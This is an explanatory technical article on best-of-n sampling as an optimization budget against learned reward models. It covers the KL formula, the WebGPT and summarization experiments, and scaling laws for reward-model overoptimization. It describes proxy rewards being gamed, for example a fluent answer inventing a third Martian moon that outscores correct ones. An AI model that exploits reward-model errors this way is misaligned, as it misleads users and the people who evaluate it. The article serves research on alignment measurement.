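# Best-of-n sampling as an optimization budget against a learned reward model

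## Best-of-n sampling, reward models and the idea of an optimization budget

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The system draws n independent responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. Engineers also call the method reranking or, loosely, rejection sampling. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reserves the name rejection sampling for a related method that then trains the model on the highest-scoring responses. He adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a single query, often rely on techniques related to best-of-n.

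The scores usually come from a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so a high score is useful only as far as it tracks quality. Raising n means searching harder for a high score. So n works like a budget for that search, and an operator can set it too high.

### How a reward model learns to score

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, so training starts from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer. A training set contains thousands of such judgments. *Learning to summarize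 from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released 64,832 of them, each a choice between two summaries of a Reddit post.

To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs one number. Write that number r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a predicted preference:

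P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that judges will split evenly. It predicts that 73% will favor a response that leads by 1, and 88% a response that leads by 2. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over the comparisons, where y_c is the response the judge chose and y_r the one they rejected. If the chosen response leads by 2, this loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected response's. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions, and a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

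### Why the score is only a proxy

The score r is the proxy reward. The true reward, r*, is the quality people actually want, and nobody observes it directly. The two differ for several reasons, some of which appear in the summarization work. The labels are noisy. Stiennon and colleagues found that the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and the hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77%. The comparisons also covered a fairly narrow range of summaries.

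Some of the errors had a pattern. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Another test used the post's title as the summary and compared it with the same title repeated twice. The larger reward model ranked the repeated title higher in about 42% of cases.

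A reward model with faults like these can still rank most pairs correctly. But Liu and colleagues explain that the error on the response that optimization selects matters, rather than average accuracy. Suppose r = r* + e, where e is the error. Choosing the highest r favors responses with a high e as well as those with a high r*, and a harder search has more chances to find a response whose score is mostly error.

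Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) present it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, as Lambert points out, the gain in proxy reward is real, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the true objective.

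### The algorithm, with an example

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The language model that supplies the draws is the reference policy, π_ref. Best-of-n then runs as follows:

1. Draw n responses y₁, …, yₙ independently from π_ref for the prompt x.
2. Compute the proxy reward r(x, yᵢ) of each.
3. Return the response with the highest proxy reward.

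Only the ranking counts. Doubling every score, or stretching the scale in any other way that keeps the order, leaves the choice unchanged.

Suppose the prompt is "How many moons does Mars have?" and n is 4. The numbers below are invented and assume a reward model that tends to give higher scores to long, confident answers.

| Response | Proxy reward r | True reward r* |
|---|---|---|
| "Two." | 0.6 | 0.8 |
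| "Two, Phobos and Deimos." | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| "One, Phobos." | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A polished paragraph on Phobos, Deimos and a third moon that does not exist | 1.9 | 0.2 |

Best-of-4 returns the polished paragraph, which describes a moon that doesn't exist. A smaller n would have done better on average. Picking one of the four responses at random gives a mean true reward of 0.53. Picking two at random and keeping the higher-scoring one gives 0.57. With three the mean drops to 0.40, and with all four it is 0.20. The mean proxy reward rises throughout, from 1.05 to 1.52, 1.78 and 1.90, so someone watching only the scores would miss the decline. In a 2022 post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI recommends averaging over subsets in this way for real measurements, because one large batch of responses then gives an estimate for every smaller n.

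### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, but it still creates a new policy, because the responses that reach users follow different probabilities from the responses the model generates. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy to the new policy π:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all responses y.

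The KL divergence is the expected log ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's, with the expectation taken under the new policy. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, each with probability 1/2 under the reference policy, and A has the higher proxy reward. Best-of-2 returns B only when both draws are B, which happens a quarter of the time, so the new policy returns A with probability 3/4. The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy is 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats. It would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for a policy that always returned A, and zero for an unchanged policy. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.14 instead of 0.13, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though researchers often call it one.

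KL divergence from the reference policy is a useful measure of optimization for three reasons. First, it is large when a new policy favors responses that the reference policy would rarely produce, and a reward model's scores are less reliable on such responses because it learns from roughly the kind the reference policy writes. Second, it measures selectivity. In an example from OpenAI, a policy that samples until a response falls in a chosen set has a KL equal to minus the logarithm of that set's probability, so accepting only the top 1% of responses gives a KL of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Third, it doesn't depend on how the new policy was produced, so it can be applied to any method. Gao and colleagues treat KL as "a resource to be spent", but they warn against using it to compare methods, because a policy can move far from the reference in ways unrelated to reward.

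Reinforcement learning is the other common way to raise the same score. It adjusts the model's weights over many rounds so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Because an unrestrained policy would drift toward whatever the reward model overrates, practitioners subtract a penalty, and training maximizes the expected value of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β sets the penalty per nat. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps the outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. Lowering β therefore has roughly the same effect as raising n. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their larger model by reinforcement learning, after which a query needs only one response. Best-of-n needs no further training of the policy but must generate n responses for every query. OpenAI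 reports that best-of-64, though simpler, beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web.

### In what sense n is a budget

In the plainest sense, the optimization budget is compute. Each extra response must be generated and scored, so compute grows in proportion to n while each addition brings less improvement, a tradeoff that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes as fundamental to the method. Suppose that true reward follows a bell curve and that selection could use r* itself. The best of 10 responses would then average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general rule for such a Gaussian setting, in which the expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 log n).

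The number of samples, n, also determines how strongly selection optimizes for the proxy reward. At n = 1, the reward model has no influence. At n = 100, the user receives the highest-scoring of 100 responses, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is larger. Stiennon and colleagues gave a formula for this divergence in 2020.

Unlike an ordinary computing budget, an optimization budget can do harm when all of it is used. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) links this danger directly to n, because the method is more likely to select a response on which r and r* disagree when there are more responses. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain simply how this happens when answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds only if the best-scoring right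 answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Among ten answers of each kind, the top right answer scores about 2.5 on average and the top wrong one about 2.3. Among a hundred of each, the figures are 3.5 and 3.8, so wrong answers now tend to win. This happens because the outcome depends less on the mean scores and more on the upper tails as n grows.

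Real reward models often show this pattern. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, using reward models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Right answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall in quality for open-ended writing, which has no answer key, using a large reward model in place of human judges.

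### Why a perfect checker is different

Some tasks have a checker that is never wrong. The proof checker Lean, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. If each response is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and a perfect checker will find it. With p = 0.1, that chance is 65% for ten responses and 99.5% for fifty. At worst, a larger n wastes computation.

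In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of sampling more responses depends heavily on how the correct ones are identified. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests as the check, going from one response to 250 raised the share of solved issues from 15.9% to 56%. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style word problems, going from 100 responses per problem to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct response from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when a majority vote or a reward model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods often failed to select a correct response when there was one.

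Unit tests are imperfect checkers too, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) stresses that wrong programs sometimes pass them. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analyzes a checker that only accepts or rejects, where the system submits a random accepted response. The success rate still never falls as n grows, but it levels off at the share of accepted responses that are correct. If 10% of responses are correct and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, the ceiling is 69%. If the system instead submits the top-scoring response, its long-run success rate depends on the share of the very highest-scoring responses that are correct. That share can be lower than the success rate at a modest n, so increasing n further can make results worse.

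Anyone choosing n for a learned reward model therefore needs to know how many nats a given n uses, and at what n the true reward peaks for a reward model of a given quality. It also matters whether a nat used by best-of-n does the same damage as a nat used by reinforcement learning. Choosing n for a live system is difficult in practice because r takes little compute to evaluate, but nobody can measure r* when making the choice.

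## 2020 to 2022: a formula for how far best-of-n moves a model

The formula first appeared in a footnote to an appendix. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know whether best-of-n or reinforcement learning had moved further from the supervised model that both started from. For best-of-n, they noted, the KL divergence has an exact expression:

KL(πₙ ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here πₙ is the best-of-n policy, and log is the natural logarithm. The footnote contains no derivation. OpenAI returned to the formula two years later in the post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which paired it with a way of estimating the true reward.

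This formula is useful because it gives the KL from n alone, and the usual way of measuring KL doesn't work for best-of-n. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, researchers sample responses and compare the probabilities that the old and new networks assign to them. Best-of-n doesn't produce a new network, so researchers can't get a response's new probability directly from one.

### Deriving it from reward ranks

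For a given prompt, the rank u of a response y is the probability that a fresh draw from the reference policy has a proxy reward no higher than y's. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the reference policy's draws. Assuming that no two responses tie and no single response is likely enough to turn up twice, the rank of a random draw is uniform on [0, 1], since a tenth of draws land in the top tenth, a hundredth in the top hundredth, and so on.

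Replacing responses with their ranks does not change which one best-of-n selects, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and u puts the responses in the same order as r. Without ties, each rank also belongs to just one response, so the KL divergence between two policies is the same over ranks as over responses.

The next step is to find how the winner's rank is distributed. The highest of n draws has a rank of at most t only if all n draws do. Each does so with probability t, and the draws are independent, so the probability is tⁿ. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write this argument out in full. Differentiating tⁿ gives the density of the winner's rank:

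density of the winner at rank u = n · u^(n−1)

A single draw from the reference policy has density 1 at every rank, so n · u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u. With n = 4, the best response becomes four times as probable, a median response half as probable, and a response at the 10th percentile 1/250 as probable. Only responses above about the 63rd percentile become more probable.

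KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, with the average taken over winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du
= log n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

Integration by parts takes care of the remaining integral. It equals uⁿ · log u evaluated from 0 to 1, which is zero at both ends, minus ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du, which is 1/n. So the integral is −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

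For n = 2 this comes to log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19 nats.

OpenAI offers a rougher derivation that gives nearly the same result. Best-of-n does something like keeping the top 1/n of the distribution, and a policy that kept exactly the top 1/n would have a KL of log n. This estimate is too high because best-of-n picks a sample from below the top 1/n whenever all n draws miss it. The probability of that is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 32% for n = 4 and approaches 37% as n grows. Subtracting (n − 1)/n corrects for this. The correction is zero for n = 1 and never exceeds one nat.

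### The reward model drops out

The formula does not depend on the reward model r. If an engineer replaced a good reward model with one that gave every response an arbitrary fixed score, best-of-64 would move the policy just as far, but the move would be useless. For a given n, the formula also gives the same value for every prompt, language model and response length. It measures how strongly the procedure selects, but not whether the selected responses are good.

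The formula gives the KL for the whole response, regardless of its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries shorter than 48 tokens. At 48 tokens, the 3.17 nats of best-of-64 come to a little under 0.07 nats per token. A KL from reinforcement learning is comparable with the formula only if it is also summed over the response.

The assumptions about ties and repeats are easier to overlook. OpenAI states that the formula holds for a distribution with no point masses, meaning no single outcome has positive probability. No language model meets this condition, because every response it can write has some positive probability. In practice, the formula requires that n draws rarely contain the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues point out that the post's derivation leaves this assumption implicit.

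For long, open-ended answers the assumption is usually harmless, but it fails when the model has only a few likely responses, and the formula then overstates the KL. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, best-of-2 had a true KL of 0.13 nats, against 0.19 from the formula. Temperature, which controls how random the draws are, can also cause an overestimate. At temperature zero all n draws are identical and best-of-n changes nothing, yet the formula's value still grows with n. Tied scores have the same effect. If a pass-or-fail checker accepts 10% of responses, and the system returns a random accepted one, the KL cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, for any n. Beirami and colleagues later proved that the formula is always an upper bound on the KL.

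### How many samples a nat costs

The formula gives these values:

| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Once n is past a few dozen, the correction hardly changes, so adding one nat means adding about one to log n, which multiplies n by e, or about 2.72. Going one nat beyond best-of-64 takes 176 samples in total, one nat beyond best-of-1,000 takes about 2,720, and one nat beyond best-of-60,000 takes about 163,000. A KL of 20 nats would require some 1.3 billion samples for every prompt.

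OpenAI therefore considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization and uses reinforcement learning for more. In its summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. The last two rows of the table correspond to the work of Gao and colleagues, who chose their equations for best-of-n after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested them on a run with n up to 60,000.

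Each nat also raises the proxy reward less as n grows. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve, going from one sample to two raises the expected top score by 0.56 standard deviations and uses 0.19 nats. Going from 32 samples to 64 raises it by only 0.27 standard deviations and uses 0.68 nats. Both steps double the compute, but the second uses more than three times as many nats and raises the score about half as much.

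### Estimating the true reward for every n at once

The formula gives how far a policy has moved. To see whether the move helped, researchers must also estimate the expected true reward of the response that best-of-n returns. The obvious method, running best-of-n many times and averaging r* over the winners, wastes most of the responses. A hundred trials of best-of-64 use 6,400 responses, discard all but a hundred, and give an estimate only for n = 64.

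Averaging over subsets, as in the example of the moons of Mars, avoids this waste. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues describe the method in an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021). It needs one pool of N responses, where N is at least the largest n of interest. For each n, it averages the true rewards of the winners of all subsets of size n.

Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward, so that y₍₁₎ has the lowest score and y₍N₎ the highest. The response in position i wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. There are C(i−1, n−1) ways to choose those members, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a, and there are C(N, n) subsets altogether. So the estimate is a weighted average:

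estimate = Σ wᵢ · r*(y₍ᵢ₎), where wᵢ = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).

With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs. The lowest-scoring response wins none of them, the next wins one, the third wins two and the top response wins three. Applied to the invented answers about Mars, the calculation is:

| Response, in order of r | Weight for n = 2 | True reward r* | Weight × r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One, Phobos." | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
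| "Two." | 1/6 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| "Two, Phobos and Deimos." | 2/6 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| The polished paragraph with a third moon | 3/6 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The sum matches the earlier figure of 0.57. For n = 3 the weights become 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/4.

The weights add up to 1 because every subset has one winner. The estimator is also unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many pools. Each subset consists of n independent draws, and averaging over subsets doesn't change the expected value, even though the subsets overlap.

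Overlap limits the estimate's precision. The top response in the pool always has weight n/N, so half the estimate depends on that response's true reward when n is half of N, and all of it does when n equals N. The curve is therefore noisiest at the largest values of n, where a researcher would look for a decline, so N should be several times the largest n of interest.

r* is harder to obtain. Human judgments of every response in every pool would have cost too much, so Nakano and colleagues trained a second, "validation" reward model on a separate part of the data and used its score in place of r*. For n up to 64, the estimates predicted human preferences well. The researchers expected the estimates to become too high at large enough n, because selection would eventually overoptimize the validation model as well. That is plausible, since two models trained on judgments from the same people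 about the same kinds of answers probably share some mistakes, and the validation model can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share.

With the formula and the estimator, researchers can plot a curve of estimated quality against KL from one pool of samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues used both for their best-of-n measurements.

### How the summarization project used best-of-n

In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n mainly as a research tool. They trained their final models by reinforcement learning, and used best-of-n to produce summaries for people to judge and to test how far they could optimize a score before the summaries got worse.

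The first use was to collect training data. The project trained its reward models in rounds, and often used the reward model from one round to select the summaries that labelers compared in the next. The values of n were 8, 63, 64, 128, 256 and 512, or 1.2 to 5.2 nats by the formula. All the draws came from supervised models at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers had no theory behind these numbers, and said they had no "systematic plan" for which policies to sample and went with what seemed best at the time.

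The choices still affected what the final reward models learned, because their training data had far more comparisons with mildly selected summaries than with heavily selected ones. Just under 8,000 comparisons included a best-of-8 summary, but only 328 included a best-of-512 summary.

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to test the scores themselves, with n as high as 2,048, or 6.6 nats. They drew summaries from their supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters and selected the best by one of four scores. Three came from reward models: the two final ones and an earlier version trained on about 75% as much data. The fourth was ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Human judges then evaluated the selected summaries.

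Best-of-n suits such a test because it does not depend on the scale of a score. ROUGE scores and reward model scores can't be compared directly, but selecting the best of 128 samples by either one moves the policy by the same 3.9 nats, provided that ties and repeats are rare. Summary quality peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and it was substantially lower at that peak. It also fell much faster as n increased further. The useful n therefore depends heavily on the score used for selection, even when the language model and the task stay the same.

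The footnote with the formula belongs to a comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning in the same appendix. At equal average proxy reward, labelers judged the two methods to be about equally good, but the reinforcement learning policy had moved further from the supervised model. As the researchers lowered the penalty β from 0.10 to 0.05 against one reward model, the KL of the trained policy rose from 3.8 to 19 nats. Best-of-n would need about 485 million samples per post to reach 19 nats. Choosing n fixes the KL, or at least a ceiling on it, in advance, whereas the KL that results from a given β is known only after training.

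### How WebGPT arrived at 4, 16 and 64

Nakano and colleagues used best-of-n in their main system, WebGPT. They first trained GPT-3 models to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser, then trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. Each sample was a full session of searching, reading, quoting and writing, so best-of-64 required 64 sessions per question.

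They chose n by asking how best to spend a fixed amount of compute per question. An operator can use a bigger model or take more samples from a smaller one. Nakano and colleagues varied both, scored the results with the validation reward model, and looked for combinations that no cheaper combination could match. Some selection was generally worth the compute, they found, but not too much. The three systems they took forward from this analysis, and the points at which they stopped reinforcement learning for models of the same sizes, were:

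| Model size (parameters) | Chosen n | KL of best-of-n by the formula | KL at which reinforcement learning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 0.64 nats | 10.5 nats |
| 13 billion | 16 | 1.84 nats | 6.8 nats |
| 175 billion | 64 | 3.17 nats | about 12 nats |

The efficient n rose with the size of the model. If the compute needed for an answer is proportional to the number of parameters, sixteen answers from the 13-billion-parameter model take about a fifth more compute than one answer from the 175-billion-parameter model, leaving aside scoring. A rough explanation for "not too much" is that doubling n and doubling the model take about the same compute, but at some point doubling the model improves the score more. Each doubling of n adds less than the one before, whereas doubling the policy's parameters raised its score by roughly 0.09 on the reward model's scale, though the trend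 was noisy.

The researchers therefore chose these values of n based on compute, not on the risk of overoptimization. All three systems stayed within about 3 nats, in the range where the validation model still agreed with people. For reinforcement learning, the researchers set a budget directly in nats. They compared a couple of KL limits for the largest model by human evaluation and used the results to guide the limits for the two smaller models.

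OpenAI says that even best-of-4 significantly boosted human preference, though it moves the model by at most 0.64 nats. With best-of-64, people preferred the 175-billion model's answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time. The reinforcement learning model won 58% of the time against the same baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those win rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32, so selection gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

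The comparison is uneven, and Nakano and colleagues list several reasons why best-of-n may have done better than reinforcement learning. It used 64 times as many attempts per question. Browsing is unpredictable, and a system with many attempts can visit more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning of its settings. Finally, the reward model's training comparisons came mostly from the imitation-trained models and from best-of-n, so it may have been better at judging the kind of answers that best-of-n finds than the kind that reinforcement learning moves toward.

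Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement learning model improved little on best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied, which left less to choose from. They also note that both methods optimize the same reward model, and reinforcement learning in particular can easily overoptimize it.

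## 2022 to 2023: true quality rises and falls under best-of-n and reinforcement learning

By 2022 several research groups had seen quality fall when they optimized too hard against a reward model, but nobody had measured the fall carefully because human labels were too expensive. Neighboring points on a curve of quality against optimization differ only slightly in quality, so each point takes many human comparisons, and fitting an equation takes many points. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with one large reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized against the smaller ones while tracking the large one's score.

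### A reward model in place of human judges

The large model, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, a project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Its score stands in for r*. The reference policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people. It generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, 90,000 for training the proxies and 10,000 for testing them. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones that were barely better than chance.

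These labels contain no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred, however small the margin. Human labelers are much less consistent, so these proxies trained on cleaner labels than a real reward model does.

Gao and colleagues then optimized each proxy with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes a policy in many small steps, and all but one set of runs had the KL penalty set to zero. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

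### Two equations for the rise and fall

Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, which is the natural scale because KL behaves like a squared distance. If R is the average gold score, these equations fit the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The constants differ between the two methods, so the α in one equation can't be compared with the α in the other.

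Multiplying out the best-of-n equation gives R = α√KL − β·KL. The second term subtracts β from the gold score for each nat, while the first term adds less with each further nat. In the equation for reinforcement learning, the loss term is βd log d, which grows more slowly than βd², so the curve is more drawn out. That equation can't be right for very small d, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new equation predicted the later part of the curve substantially worse.

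The researchers found both equations by trial, without a theory to derive them from, so how well the equations predict new data matters more than how well they fit the original data. The researchers chose the best-of-n equation using data only up to n = 1,000, and it extrapolated well to the later run with n up to 60,000. The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. They fitted the equation to the low-KL part of each curve and compared it with the rest, but they had already seen data at higher KL when they chose the equation.

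The proxy reward r was harder to predict than the gold score r*, even though anyone can compute r and nobody can observe r* in practice. The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, but with a slight bend, and a straight line extrapolated badly. This left a usable equation for r* but none for r.

### Where best-of-n peaks

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β).

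The KL at the peak is the square of this, α²/(4β²), and the gold score there is α²/(4β). (One chart caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/(2β), which is actually the location of the peak.) The number of samples n at the peak is the solution to log n − (n − 1)/n = KL. When n is larger than a few dozen, it is close to e^(KL + 1).

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that α/β = 4. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, and n is about 147. The equation also gives the share of the best possible gain that any other n would achieve:

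| n | KL in nats | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 90% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 99% |
| 147 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 66% |

The gain would disappear only at 16 nats, four times the KL of the peak, which corresponds to about 24 million samples.

The best n is very sensitive to the fitted constants because it grows exponentially with the square of α/β. True quality peaks at about 25 samples if the ratio is 3 and at about 1,400 if it is 5. But quality changes little near the peak. If the actual ratio is 4, an operator who chose 25 or 1,400 samples by mistake would still get 94% of the maximum gain. Only a very large error in n would lose much of the gain, though setting n too high also wastes a lot of compute.

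For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain disappears at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL. If the peak came at 10 nats, the policy would return to the reference policy's quality at about 74 nats.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

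| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

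Best-of-10 sampling selects the traditional answer, a sponge, but best-of-100 does not. The gold score then recovers, and it is highest for the pothole answer. The best n for an average prompt is therefore a poor guide to the best n for a particular prompt. The gold reward model also rates some answers differently than many people would.

### What moves the peak

With the policy and the amount of data held constant, both constants for best-of-n changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α was enough for all sizes, and only β changed. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so each step away from the reference policy did less damage. From these trends, the researchers could predict the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with a proxy of a given size.

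The largest proxies may look better than they should. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues warn that using a synthetic gold model as the ground truth gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The likely reason, as with WebGPT's validation model, is that the proxy and the gold model make some of the same mistakes.

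More data also improved the proxies, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out data, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Data affected α and β less regularly than proxy size did, and researchers returned to the effect of data in 2026 with a scaling law for preference data.

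The researchers also suspected that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whether that loss resulted from their size or their data. They found some weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. If it is true, an engineer could use the loss to judge how far to optimize against a reward model before starting.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and policy size made surprisingly little difference. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. For best-of-n, equal KL means equal n, so on this evidence an operator who moved to a better language model but kept the old reward model could leave n roughly where it was. The evidence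 is thin, since it covers only two policy sizes.

### Why the gold score falls

If the error e in r = r* + e is random noise, independent of r*, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for high r raises r* and e in proportion to their variances. When the noise variance is one third that of r*, a response that scores 1 point above average on r is on average 0.75 points above average on r*. The proxy r overstates the improvement, but average r* keeps rising however high r goes, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in true quality.

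Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy saw in training. If longer answers were nearly always better in the training comparisons, a proxy could learn that longer is always better, and heavy optimization would then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. OpenAI had seen this happen in other experiments. In their account, ordinary noise affects α, and failures on unfamiliar responses affect β. A commenter on the forum post that announced the paper doubted that the two effects separate cleanly. Gao and colleagues replied that at least part of the noise does, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

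If unfamiliar responses are the problem, collecting new labels along the way should help, and the equation for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of how much. One could divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score would be βd log k higher than with a single stage. Four stages would multiply the gain by about 2.4 at the distance where a single stage would peak. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and the estimate must fail for large k because the equation breaks down for very short stages.

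### Three yardsticks for comparing the methods

Whether best-of-n or reinforcement learning makes better use of a reward model depends on what the comparison holds equal: KL, proxy reward or compute.

At equal KL, the gold score rises and falls more slowly under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO starts each step from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward. For example, a policy that opened every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference policy uses 1% of the time would add 4.6 nats of KL without raising the reward.

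This is why they warn against using KL to compare methods, though it is a good measure within one method. Reinforcement learning moved the largest WebGPT model nearly four times as many nats as best-of-64 did, but this does not mean that it optimized nearly four times as hard. From 2024 on, theorists explained why policies with equal KL can differ so much.

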